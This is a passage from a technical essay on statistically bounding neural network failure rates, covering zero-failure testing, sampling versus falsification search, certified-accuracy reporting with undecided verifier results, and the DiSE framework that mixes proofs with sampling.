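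**The network must stay the same.** If three of 1,000 inputs fail and the developers retrain the network until all 1,000 pass, the passes may only show that it has learned those inputs. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as support for a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. A repair can also introduce new faults, and Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the system.

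Choosing between versions causes a similar problem. Suppose 20 versions each have a failure rate of 0.003, and a team tests each on its own sample of 1,000. The chance that at least one version shows no failures is about 64%. If the versions existed before the tests, the team can divide the permitted 5% error by 20, which raises the bound from 3/n to 6/n. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studies AI agents that reuse a benchmark to judge changes to themselves, and it also divides its permitted error among several exact bounds.

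### Why search steps do not count as random draws

A falsification search that runs the network a million times without finding a violation does not justify a bound of three in a million on the failure rate. The search picks inputs for their low margins rather than for how often they occur in use, and each step depends on the one before. The outputs can also determine the number of runs, as when FFN stops because its box has become too small. If the developers then retrain the network on what the search finds, the network also depends on the sample.

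The error is large on the spike network. Suppose a gradient search uses 1,000 uniformly random starts and takes 1,000 steps from each. A search that starts on a flat part never moves, so it runs the network on the same input 1,000 times. In about 14% of campaigns, every start lands on a flat part, and the million runs cover only 1,000 different inputs. Treating them as a million draws would give an upper bound of 0.000003 on the failure rate, but the true rate is more than 300 times higher.

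Counting search steps gives a cautious estimate of the failure rate only if low margins lead to the failures, because only then does the search look where failures are most likely. If low margins lead somewhere else, most of the million runs are spent away from the failures and give no information about the rest of the input space.

The random starting points can count toward n if the team draws them independently from the input distribution and runs the network on each one before moving it, because they are then an ordinary random sample. A search with 128 such starts and ten steps from each gives n = 128 and a bound of 0.023 on the failure rate.

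The simplest remedy is to use the search only to find failures and to measure their rate on a fresh random sample. Phan, Grosu and colleagues did something similar in *How to Learn a Model Checker* (2017), where they trained networks to predict whether a system could reach an unsafe state. They added training examples close to the rare dangerous states, but tested the networks on a separate uniform sample so that the measured error rates would be unbiased.

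### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

Estimating the failure rate from a fresh sample takes many simulations when failures are rare. Importance sampling reduces the number needed by drawing more inputs from regions where failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. A falsification search can legitimately be used to suggest those regions.

Suppose a search has found the spike network's violation at 0.501. The team draws 1,000 new inputs uniformly between 0.5 and 0.502, and about 500 of them fail. That interval contains 0.002 of the original distribution, so each failure gets a weight of 0.002. The estimated failure rate is 0.002 × 500/1,000 = 0.001, with a standard error of about 3% of that estimate. Plain sampling would need about a million draws to be as precise.

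If there is a second spike of the same size near 0.8 that the search has missed, the true rate doubles to 0.002, but the estimate stays at 0.001 with the same small standard error. The usual protection is to draw some inputs, say half, from the whole range. Those that land outside the narrow interval then have a weight of 2. In 61% of campaigns with 1,000 draws, no draw hits the second spike and the estimate is still about 0.001. A single hit raises it by 0.002, to about 0.003. The estimate is now right on average, but usually too low and sometimes much too high.

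Multilevel splitting approaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the input distribution and compute their margins.
2. Find the level that the lowest tenth of the margins fall below, and keep those 100 inputs.
3. Copy them until there are 1,000 again. Move each copy by small random steps that respect the input distribution, and cancel any step that takes the margin back above the level.
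4. Repeat with lower levels until the level reaches zero, then multiply the fractions together.

Nine levels of one-tenth each give a failure rate of 10^−9. With ten random steps per copy, that takes fewer than 100,000 runs.

The method needs margins that fall gradually towards the failures. On the spike network, nearly every input has a margin of exactly 0.5, so there is no lowest tenth to keep. If none of the first 1,000 inputs leads towards a separate group of failures, the later rounds will probably miss that group too. The random steps also have to spread the copies out, or the 1,000 inputs will be little more than 100 inputs counted ten times.

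In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues developed a related method that replaces the hard levels with gradual ones and uses the margin's gradient. Their accuracy guarantee applies to large samples whose random steps have spread out well, and they assume the input distribution is known. Ray and Thakkar note that rare-event methods typically report a single estimate, or an interval that is reliable only for large samples. The zero-failure bound is cruder but exact at any sample size.

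### One failure in a billion

For a bound of 10^−9, the formula gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 10^−9), or about three billion runs without a failure. This is possible for a small network. The laptop in the FFN experiments did 3,700 runs a second, so three billion would take it a little over nine days.

But safety targets usually limit the failure rate per hour or per flight, and a controller may run many times a second. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a target of one failure in 10^9 ten-hour flights for a program that runs ten times a second. That allows a failure rate of 2.8 × 10^−15 per run. The zero-failure test then needs about 10^15 runs, which would take the same laptop about 9,000 years.

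A network that barely meets its target will also probably fail the test. If its true failure rate is exactly 10^−9, it has a 5% chance of completing three billion runs without a failure. At half that rate the chance is 22%, and at a tenth it is 74%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives a sample-size formula that assumes a true rate of about half the target and allows for failures in the sample. For a target of 10^−9 at 95% confidence, the formula gives about 7.7 billion runs.

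### The argument over ultra-reliable software

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered testing complete systems in real time. A target failure probability of 10^−9 for a ten-hour flight implies a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours. One test system would take over a million years on average to fail, and 10,000 systems running in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

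The first of two possible shortcuts they examined is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

The second shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one in a million inputs, independently of the others, two fail together on only about three inputs in 10^12. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs in which versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason: some inputs are hard for every team. Showing that joint failures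 are rare enough would take as much testing as the shortcut was meant to avoid.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year using a Bayesian argument. For an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a 50% chance of surviving another t hours. Such an observer therefore needs 10^9 failure-free hours to establish a median time to failure of 10^9 hours. An observer who claims a median of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing must have more or less believed it from the start.

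Aviation guidance at the time set no numerical target for software errors, on the grounds that the available methods could not measure them with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini thought this left a very strict requirement that nobody could show a system had met. They preferred to design the surrounding system so that its software need not be as reliable. Under UK nuclear guidelines, for instance, nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

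Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, and they reject some readers' view that the earlier paper set a fixed limit. They add that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment works and judges each output correctly. For a network property, judging is easy because it only requires comparing a few outputs, so the input distribution is then the weakest part of the claim.

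In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) shows that reliability can be measured in at least one useful case but doubts that measuring it is practical in all such cases. Standards are therefore unlikely to require such measurement, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

### What prior evidence can save

If a team has good reason to expect a low failure rate before the test, it can get by with fewer runs. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many fewer from two numbers: a goal ε, which is much stricter than the required bound p, and the team's prior confidence θ that the system meets the goal. They then look for the least favourable set of prior beliefs that fits these numbers. With no failures, it puts all the remaining doubt at a rate just above p. After n passes, the probability that the rate is within the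 bound is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

They apply this to self-driving cars. Human drivers have about one fatal event per 92 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car is as safe as a human driver, the classical method needs 275 million miles without a fatality. With 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles are enough. With only 10% prior confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million.

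The same formula can be applied to a target of 10^−9 per run, with a goal of 10^−11:

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 billion |
| 50% | 3.0 billion |
| 90% | 0.75 billion |
| 95% | none |

The result in the last row comes entirely from the prior, because the team is already 95% confident before the first run. The result is therefore only as reliable as the team's reasons for being so confident. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on verified safety subsystems and on how similar systems have performed. Such a prior also needs records of how often "proved" properties later turn out to be false, but Littlewood and Strigini remarked in 2011 that hardly anyone keeps them.

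A simulation that finds no counterexample could also supply the prior, since a property that holds has a failure rate of zero. In the last section's example, a search with a detection probability of 0.21 left a 56% probability that the property held. Using 56% as θ and zero as the goal for the failure rate reduces the number of runs needed only from three billion to about 2.7 billion. The stronger search left a 95% probability that the property held, which would make the runs unnecessary, but only if its detection probability really was 0.95.

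Using a "noninformative" prior does little to avoid the choice of a prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that different noninformative priors can give conflicting advice when there are no failures. After 1,000 passes, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.003, while the Jeffreys prior, also standard, gives about 0.0019.

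The savings also depend on the test producing few failures. In a scenario with 43 fatalities, the method of Zhao and colleagues leads to a requirement 10 to 20 times higher than the other methods give, even with the 90% prior, because so many failures are hard to reconcile with the goal. The method also never supports a claim stricter than the goal, however long the test runs without a failure.

Some of the evidence from an old version of the system can count toward a new one. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is more than twice what the old version needed, because the assessors started with strong evidence that the old version met its safety goal, while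 for the new version they have only their belief that it is no worse.

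## Counting properties when some remain undecided

A failure rate describes how often a single property fails. Many published claims instead count properties, for example that a network is robust on 60% of its test images. An image with one bad perturbation then counts the same as an image with millions. If a verifier leaves some properties undecided, the results give only a lower and an upper limit on the share that hold.

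### From a share to an interval

Suppose a verifier proves P of N properties, finds counterexamples to V and leaves U undecided. The share of properties that hold is between P/N, if every undecided property is false, and (P + U)/N = 1 − V/N, if every one is true. This interval has width U/N.

For the wide CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved 6,028 of the 10,000 properties and timed out on 1,433. The other 2,539 are violated. The network misclassifies the unchanged image in 1,463 of these, and the verifier found counterexamples for the remaining 1,076. The share of properties that hold is therefore between 60.28% and 74.61%.

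The figures that Ladner and colleagues give for all six certified networks lead to these intervals:

| Image set and radius | Standard network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.04% to 72.62% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.49% to 36.83% | 34.60% to 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.81% to 30.17% | 28.35% to 32.36% |

The two intervals in each row overlap, so we cannot tell from these results which network is robust on more images. In the top row, the standard network has 576 more proofs, but the wide one has 775 more timeouts. If the same fraction of timed-out properties holds for both networks, the wide one is robust on more images when that fraction is above 576/775, or about 74%.

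The limits are only as reliable as the verdicts used to calculate them. A false proof makes the lower limit too high, and readers cannot detect this error from the count alone.

### What moves each end

A new proof raises the lower end of the interval, and a new counterexample lowers the upper end. If a search refuted 200 of the wide network's 1,433 undecided properties, the interval would become 60.28% to 72.61%. If the search ran on all 1,433 and found no counterexamples, the interval would not change, because a passing simulation leaves a property undecided. A team that knows the search's detection probability can use passing simulations to judge where in the interval the share probably lies, but it can't rule out either end.

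Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, report a case in which a separate search helped. With 120 seconds per image, their exact verifier proved 7.09% of the properties of one CIFAR-10 network, and its counterexamples put an upper limit of 33.46% on the share that hold. A 40-step gradient attack reduced that upper limit to 31.28%. The attack must therefore have refuted properties that the verifier left undecided, for at least 2.18% of the test images. Pooling the two sets of counterexamples might reduce the limit further.

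A separate search for counterexamples does not always help. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) bounds the error rate in the same way, from below with counterexamples and from above with proofs. Its verifier found a counterexample for every image on which projected gradient descent had found one, so those attacks could not have narrowed the interval.

Making the network easier to verify can narrow the interval far more than either. Xiao and colleagues first tested a handwritten-digit network trained only to resist attacks. With an hour per image, the verifier proved 19 of 100 properties, refuted four and timed out on 77, giving an interval of 19% to 96%. They then trained a similar network to have fewer non-zero weights and fewer unstable neurons. With two minutes per image, its interval was 94.33% to 94.38%. The gradient attack gave nearly the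 same upper limit for both networks, 95.04% and 95.13%, so the original network may be almost as robust as its replacement, with its lower limit of 19% due more to the difficulty of verifying it than to a lack of robustness.

### Counting undecided properties as violated

Researchers who train networks for provable robustness usually report only the lower end of the interval, which they call certified accuracy. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for such training, defines it as the share of samples that are certifiably robust, and certified error as one minus that share. For the wide network, the certified error is 39.72%, made up of 25.39% of properties known to be violated and 14.33% undecided. The term "error" is misleading because it includes the undecided properties.

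The convention is cautious. If the proofs are correct, at least 60.28% of the listed properties hold, and nobody can improve the figure by leaving hard cases undecided. However, the figure depends on the verifier as well as the network. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) finds that a network trained with one bounding method can show lower verified robustness when a different method checks it. Certified accuracy is therefore a poor basis for comparing two networks unless the same verifier checked both, and even then the comparison favours the network that is easier to verify.

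The time limit could also distort comparisons, though some evidence suggests it matters less than one might expect. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compared training methods by the best trade-offs each could reach between ordinary and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, cutting the limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 left the set of best trade-offs unchanged and reduced the total verification time for one method at radius 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208. On TinyImageNet, keeping the set unchanged required a limit of 250 seconds.

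They conclude that the field should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of raising time limits to collect a few more proofs. That is reasonable if the purpose is to rank training methods. But the ranking may not match true robustness, because a property still undecided after 1,000 seconds counts as violated under both limits.

### Giving undecided properties no score

The verification competition awards 10 points for each property a tool correctly settles. This score is suitable for comparing tools, but it doesn't measure what share of the properties hold.

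On the 60 problems drawn from the six certified networks, α,β-CROWN earned 380 points with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples, which means that between 45% and 82% of the properties hold. It would have earned the same score with 38 proofs, which would mean at least 63% hold, or with 38 counterexamples, which would mean at most 37% hold.

The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. α,β-CROWN therefore scores 100 both on these 60 problems, 22 of which it left undecided, and on ACAS Xu, where it left none undecided. Readers who want to know about the networks need the separate counts of proofs and counterexamples, which Ladner and colleagues also publish.

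### Leaving undecided properties out

The remaining option is to divide the number of proofs by the number of decided properties. Applied to the two CIFAR-10 networks at radius 2/255, the conventions give very different impressions of the same verdicts:

| | Standard network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided counted as violated | 66.04% | 60.28% |
| Undecided left out | 70.69% | 70.36% |
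| Competition points, out of 100,000 | 93,420 | 85,670 |

A gap of almost six percentage points in certified accuracy shrinks to a third of a point when the timeouts are left out.

Leaving out undecided properties gives the right share if they hold as often as decided ones. There is little reason to expect this, since time limits tend to leave the harder properties undecided. Let s be the share of decided properties that hold, and u the share of all properties that are undecided. The true share of properties that hold is then between s(1 − u) and s(1 − u) + u. The reported share s can be too high by at most su and too low by at most (1 − s)u, so the error is never larger than u.

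Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used this convention in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, a study of circuits. A circuit is a part of a network that is supposed to reproduce the whole network's behaviour on some task. They compared circuits found by testing sampled inputs with circuits found using a verifier. For each circuit, they checked whether its output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's output throughout a small region around chosen inputs. They gave the verifier, α,β-CROWN, 45 seconds of branch and bound per query.

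The circuits found with the verifier were all robust. For those found by sampling, Hadad and colleagues left out the timeouts and reported the share of the rest that were robust. The last two columns below put the timeouts back:

| Data set | Circuits | Timed out | Reported robust (standard error) | Possible range | Largest bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 1% | 46.5% (5.0) | 46.0% to 47.0% | 0.5 |
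| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 1% | 19.2% (4.0) | 19.0% to 20.0% | 0.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 129 | 1.6% | 27.6% (4.0) | 27.1% to 28.7% | 1.1 |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 100 | 5% | 9.5% (3.0) | 9.0% to 14.0% | 4.5 |

Leaving out the timeouts is defensible here. On three of the four data sets, the largest possible bias is well below the standard error, which measures the uncertainty from testing only about a hundred circuits. On TaxiNet the true figure could be as high as 14%, almost 1.5 times the reported one, but that is still far from 100%, so the paper's main comparison holds. Hadad and colleagues also report the timeout rates, so readers can work out the ranges. A timeout also reflects the verifier's 45-second limit, which is a fair reason not to count it against the circuit.

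The case is weaker for their other main experiment, which varies the activity of the components outside the circuit and leaves out 31% of the CIFAR-10 cases. They report that 46.4% of circuits were robust when the search had set the outside components to zero, and 33.3% when it had set them to their average values. If the omitted cases are included, the true figures could be anywhere from 32% to 63% for zero and from 23% to 54% for averages. The omission could therefore bias the reported figures by up to about 17 and 21 points, around three times the standard errors or more. The circuits found with the verifier still come out ahead, but the omitted cases could reverse the order of the other two methods. With that many timeouts, the interval should be reported next to the headline figure.

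### Sampling error is a separate uncertainty

The 186 ACAS Xu properties are a fixed list, so a claim about only those properties has no sampling error, and undecided properties are the only reason to give an interval. For a claim about all the images a network might encounter, the interval must also account for sampling error, because the test images are a sample from that wider population.

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) notes that certified accuracy can underestimate a classifier's expected robustness over such a population, while estimates based on attacks can overestimate it. This is true on average, but a particular sample may contain unusually many easy or hard images, so each end of the interval also needs an allowance for chance. For n independent random properties and an observed share q, the usual 95% allowance is about

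1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n)

For the wide network this is 0.96 points at the lower end and 0.85 at the upper end. The interval for the wider population is therefore about 59.3% to 75.5%. If the proportions of proofs and timeouts stayed the same, other sample sizes would give these results:

| Properties tested | Interval | Width due to sampling | Width due to undecided properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.7% to 83.1% | 18.1 points | 14.3 points |
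| 1,000 | 57.2% to 77.3% | 5.7 points | 14.3 points |
| 10,000 | 59.3% to 75.5% | 1.8 points | 14.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 60.2% to 74.7% | 0.2 points | 14.3 points |

Testing more images reduces sampling error, because chance differences between images average out, but it does not remove the uncertainty from timeouts, because the new images produce timeouts too. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of how often the verifier times out, but no information about whether the timed-out properties hold. The standard errors that Hadad and colleagues publish cover only sampling error, as standard errors normally do.

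The allowance is also valid only if nobody used the test properties to choose the network. Kaulen and colleagues report that tuning training settings on the test set seems to be common in this field. When they tuned on separate validation images instead, the trade-offs on the test set were worse in every comparison. Certified accuracy measured on the test set used for tuning is therefore likely to be too high for new images, and the formula does not correct for this.

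Once sampling error is small, extra computing time is better used on the undecided properties than on new ones, and a random sample of them can be enough. Running each of the wide network's 1,433 timeouts for another 10,000 seconds would take almost 4,000 hours, but a random sample of 100 would take at most 278. Suppose the longer runs proved 40 of the 100, refuted 30 and left 30 undecided. Applying those proportions to all 1,433 gives an estimated interval of 66.0% to 70.3% for the test set, with a margin of error from the small follow-up sample of about 1.4 points at the lower end and 1.3 at the upper end. The width due to undecided properties falls from 14.3 points to 4.3. However, the new limits are statistical estimates, whereas the original limits of 60.28% and 74.61% are certain for these 10,000 images as long as the verdicts are correct.

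## Bounding the failure rate when part of the input space is undecided

A verifier that stops partway through branch and bound has proved a property on some regions of the input space and left it undecided on others. The undecided mass, w, is the probability that an input in use falls in an undecided region. Failures can happen only in these regions, so a team that samples only from them needs far fewer runs to reach a given bound on the failure rate.

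### Sampling where the verifier stopped

If the verifier has proved every other region, an input fails only if it lands in the undecided part and violates the property there:

failure rate = w × (failure rate inside the undecided part)

The second factor is at most 1, so the failure rate is at most w even without sampling. This bound holds without a confidence level, provided the proofs and the input distribution are correct.

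Suppose the team draws n inputs at random from the undecided part, with the same relative probabilities as in use, and none fails. By the zero-failure bound, the failure probability within that part is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. If an input in use falls in that part with probability w, the overall failure rate is then at most about 3w/n. With w = 0.02 and n = 3,000, that is 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002. Sampling the whole input space would take 150,000 draws to reach the same bound, because 98% of them would land where the verifier has already proved the property.

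Ray and Thakkar apply the same formula to a target of one failure in a billion:

| Undecided mass | Failure-free draws needed inside the undecided part |
|---|---|
| 1 (nothing proved) | 3 billion |
| 10^−3 | 3 million |
| 10^−6 | 3,000 |
| 10^−9 or less | none |

If exactly one of the n draws fails, the bound becomes about 4.7w/n. The verifier may also have shown that the property fails throughout some regions, with total mass v. The failure rate is then between v and v + w, and if none of the n draws from the undecided part fails, the upper limit drops to about v + 3w/n.

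Finishing the proofs before sampling gives a tighter bound. If the verifier proves half of the undecided part safe after the team has drawn its sample, about half of the draws tested inputs that could not fail. The remaining mass is w/2 with about n/2 draws in it, so the bound stays at 3w/n. If the proof had come first, all n draws would have gone into the remaining half, and the bound would be 1.5w/n.

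The team should also treat the undecided part as one pool, even if it consists of many boxes. Suppose there are ten boxes of equal mass and the team draws 300 inputs from each. If it bounds each box separately, each bound needs 99.5% confidence for all ten to hold with 95% confidence. The failure rate is then at most 0.0175 within each box and 0.00035 overall, which is 17 times the pooled bound from the same 3,000 runs.

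### The DiSE framework

DiSE, which Ray and Thakkar published in September 2026, decides automatically where to prove and where to sample. It estimates how often an ordinary program meets a condition, given the input distribution:

1. Start with the whole input space as one open region, and run the program on a small random sample.
2. Compare two kinds of action on the open regions. One draws more inputs inside a region and runs the program on them. The other splits a region along a branch condition that earlier runs met, such as x < 50, and asks an SMT solver to prove that every input in the new region gives the same result.
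3. Take the action with the largest expected reduction in error for its cost. If the solver succeeds, close the region.
4. Stop when the total error is below the target or the budget runs out.

At any moment there are proved regions, sampled regions and regions that neither method has touched. Ray and Thakkar's theorem adds up their errors. With the chosen confidence, the estimate differs from the true rate by at most

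(mass × half-width, summed over the sampled regions) + (mass of the untouched regions) + (error in the masses themselves)

The half-width is the "plus or minus" on the failure rate inside one sampled region. A small example, with exactly known masses, shows how the terms compare:

| Regions | Mass | Knowledge of the failure rate inside | Error added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 0.98 | exactly zero | 0 |
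| Sampled | 0.015 | within 0.01 | 0.00015 |
| Untouched | 0.005 | none | 0.005 |

The untouched regions hold a quarter of the open mass but contribute 97% of the error, so the next few draws should go there.

The theorem requires that the proofs are correct, that the masses add up to one with a known limit on their total error, and that the interval for each sampled region is valid whenever the algorithm stops. The last condition is necessary because DiSE uses earlier results to choose where to sample next and when to stop. An ordinary interval is valid only at a fixed sample size, so checking it repeatedly would give DiSE many chances to stop on a wrong result.

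DiSE therefore uses a confidence sequence, which gives one interval for each sample size. With the stated probability, all of these intervals are correct at once, so the guarantee holds whenever the algorithm stops. DiSE also divides the permitted error among the regions. It fixes the maximum number of regions before the run, so the total error stays within the permitted amount even as the algorithm creates more regions.

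### The monitor example and the 126 programs

Ray and Thakkar illustrate the method with a simplified safety monitor that takes one whole number x. Small values are much more common than large ones. The program always returns "safe" if x is below 50. A fault can occur only if x is at least 50 and meets a second condition, which the solver cannot handle.

Inputs of 50 or more have a probability mass of about 0.0057, so random sampling from the full distribution reaches them about once in 175 draws. A purely symbolic method cannot resolve the second condition. DiSE proves the region below 50 with one solver call, which settles 99.43% of the mass. If the target error were 0.01, it could stop there. For a target of 0.001, it samples inside the remaining region. By the zero-failure formula, 16 draws from that region without a failure would bound the overall failure rate below 0.001, compared with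 about 3,000 from the full distribution. DiSE's own intervals need somewhat more draws because they must hold at any stopping time.

The larger test used 126 programs from a software verification competition, with whole-number inputs from 0 to 99 and small values again the most common. Ray and Thakkar compared DiSE with sampling alone and with splitting and proving alone:

| Method | Median half-width | Programs with an exact answer |
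|---|---|---|
| Sampling alone | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Proofs alone | 0.043 | 51 |
| DiSE | 0.0030 | 59 |

DiSE clearly improves on proofs alone: its interval was narrower on 50 programs, equal on 71 and wider on five. Against sampling alone the result is close to a draw, with DiSE ahead on 64 programs and behind on 62, and sampling has the narrower median. Many of these programs have a rate close to zero, where a plain sample already gives a narrow interval. (The 0.0005 is smaller than a 95% interval of the type used can be after 2,000 runs, the stated budget, so sampling alone probably had more.)

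The combination helps when failures are rare and concentrated. In a separate test on a program that classifies server loads, DiSE needed about 520 samples to decide whether the failure rate met a threshold, however close the two were. When they differed by 0.0005 or less, sampling alone had not produced an answer after 200,000 samples. For rates above roughly 1%, sampling alone was more efficient.

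The researchers also started with 601 programs and kept 126. They dropped 147 that ran past the time limit and 158 that used features the tool doesn't support, so the results describe fairly tractable programs.

### What a neural network version needs

DiSE has run only on programs with whole-number inputs, but the theorem does not require them. A version for neural networks would replace the SMT solver with a neural network verifier and could keep the confidence sequences unchanged. The verifier's proofs would have to apply to the deployed network, including its rounding.

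A statistical verdict could not close a region, because its chance of being wrong would have to count toward the permitted 5%. For example, *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses sampling to tighten a verifier's bounds, and gets answers with a stated confidence on competition problems that exact verifiers left inconclusive.

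The harder requirement is a way to compute the probability mass of a region. DiSE can add up the probabilities of individual inputs because its test programs have so few possible inputs. For a network with continuous inputs, the mass is easy to compute when the region is a box and the inputs are independent, because it is the product of the probabilities that each input falls within its side of the box. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for normally distributed inputs. A box that extends two standard deviations either side of the mean in each input has a mass of 0.954 with one input, 0.79 with five, and about 10^−62 with the 3,072 values of a small colour image.

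*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) also handles correlated normal inputs. It adds a linear layer in front of the network that turns independent inputs into correlated ones, then works with boxes of independent inputs.

If the verifier splits on neurons, its regions are no longer boxes, and their probability masses rarely have a simple formula. The team can then estimate the mass w of the undecided part by sampling, provided the final bound includes the uncertainty in that estimate. Suppose 200 of 10,000 random inputs land in the undecided part. Using half of the permitted 5% error probability for this estimate gives an upper bound on w of about 0.023. If 3,000 draws from the undecided part then produce no failures, the other half gives an upper bound of 0.0012 on the failure rate there. Multiplying the two gives an overall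 bound of 0.000028, which is 40% above the 0.00002 for a known mass of 0.02.

The team must also be able to draw inputs from the undecided part. If that part is made up of boxes, the team can pick a box with probability proportional to its mass and then draw each input within the box's sides. Otherwise, it can draw from the full distribution and discard inputs in proved regions. This reduces the number of network runs, but still requires 150,000 draws to get 3,000 useful ones in the first example.

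For images, the main obstacle is the input distribution, because nobody has a formula for the probability of a photograph. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) trains a second network to model the distribution. The design of this second network lets a verifier restrict its search to the most typical inputs with a specified total probability. A proof that the original network is correct on the most typical 99% would limit its failure rate to 1%, but only under the learned distribution.

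### Counting and enumerating regions of a network

Researchers have worked on a closely related problem since at least 2021, mostly for uniformly distributed inputs, where a region's probability mass equals its share of the volume. In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli called the share of inputs that violate the property the violation rate. Their tool ProVe repeatedly halves the input region and bounds the network's outputs on each part, down to a set precision. It gives an overestimate of the violation rate, and the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of rounds of halving.

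*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for counting violations exactly. For each region, a verifier checks whether any input violates the property and whether any input satisfies it. If only one kind of input exists, the region is entirely violating or entirely safe. If both exist, the method splits the region and repeats the checks on each part. On a small network with two inputs, each rounded to two decimals, it counts 8,951 violations among 10,201 input pairs, a rate of 87.7%.

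Exact counting is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT formula, which researchers expect to be harder than finding one. Marzari and colleagues therefore add a randomised method, CountingProVe. It repeatedly cuts the region so that each side contains about half of a sample of violations, and keeps one side at random. When the remaining piece is small enough to count exactly, it scales the count back up. This gives a lower bound on the violation rate with a stated confidence.

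Enumeration goes further than counting because it returns the regions themselves. Marzari's thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, describes the aim as both locating and measuring unsafe regions. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) states that an exact list is infeasible for realistic networks and proposes an approximate method called ε-ProVe. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) defines an approximate version of the task, in which a set of boxes must cover a chosen share of the safe volume with a stated probability. Inputs outside the boxes may still be safe, so they count as undecided.

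For a failure-rate bound, the method of Boetius and colleagues is the most directly useful. It splits the input space into boxes, always taking those with the largest mass first, and sorts them into proved, violated and undecided. Its lower and upper limits are certain at every moment of the run. They compared it with an exact counter and with ε-ProVe on three ACAS Xu networks, for the rate at which uniform inputs violate property 2:

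| Network | Limits after 1 minute | Limits after 1 hour | Exact count (time) | ε-ProVe, 99.9% upper bound (time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4_3 | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 3.61% (65 s) |
| 4_9 | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 0.73% (20 s) |
| 5_8 | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) | 4.52% (57 s) |

For networks 4_3 and 5_8, the guaranteed limits available after ten seconds were already tighter than ε-ProVe's statistical limits. For 4_9, ε-ProVe took less than a minute and gave a tighter limit than the guaranteed one available after a minute.

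The undecided mass, which is the gap between the two limits, shrinks slowly. The boundary between safe and violating inputs passes through every box that stays undecided. Halving the width of these boxes halves their total mass, but with five inputs it multiplies their number by about 2^4, or 16. By that estimate, 60 times as much computing should reduce the undecided mass by a factor of 2.8. From one minute to one hour, it fell by a factor of 2.6 on two of the networks and 7.4 on the third. Sampling needs much less additional computing at this stage, since halving 3w/n takes only twice as many draws.

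On network 4_3, for example, the undecided mass after an hour was 0.63 percentage points, and about half of it violated the property. Another 3,000 random draws from the undecided part would estimate the failure rate to within about 0.01 points, with 95% confidence. Sampling the whole region from the start would have been quicker, because about 4.2 million draws give the same precision and take 19 minutes at the speed of the laptop in the FFN experiments. The hour of proofs is worthwhile if the team needs limits that are certain, or if failures are much rarer than on this network.

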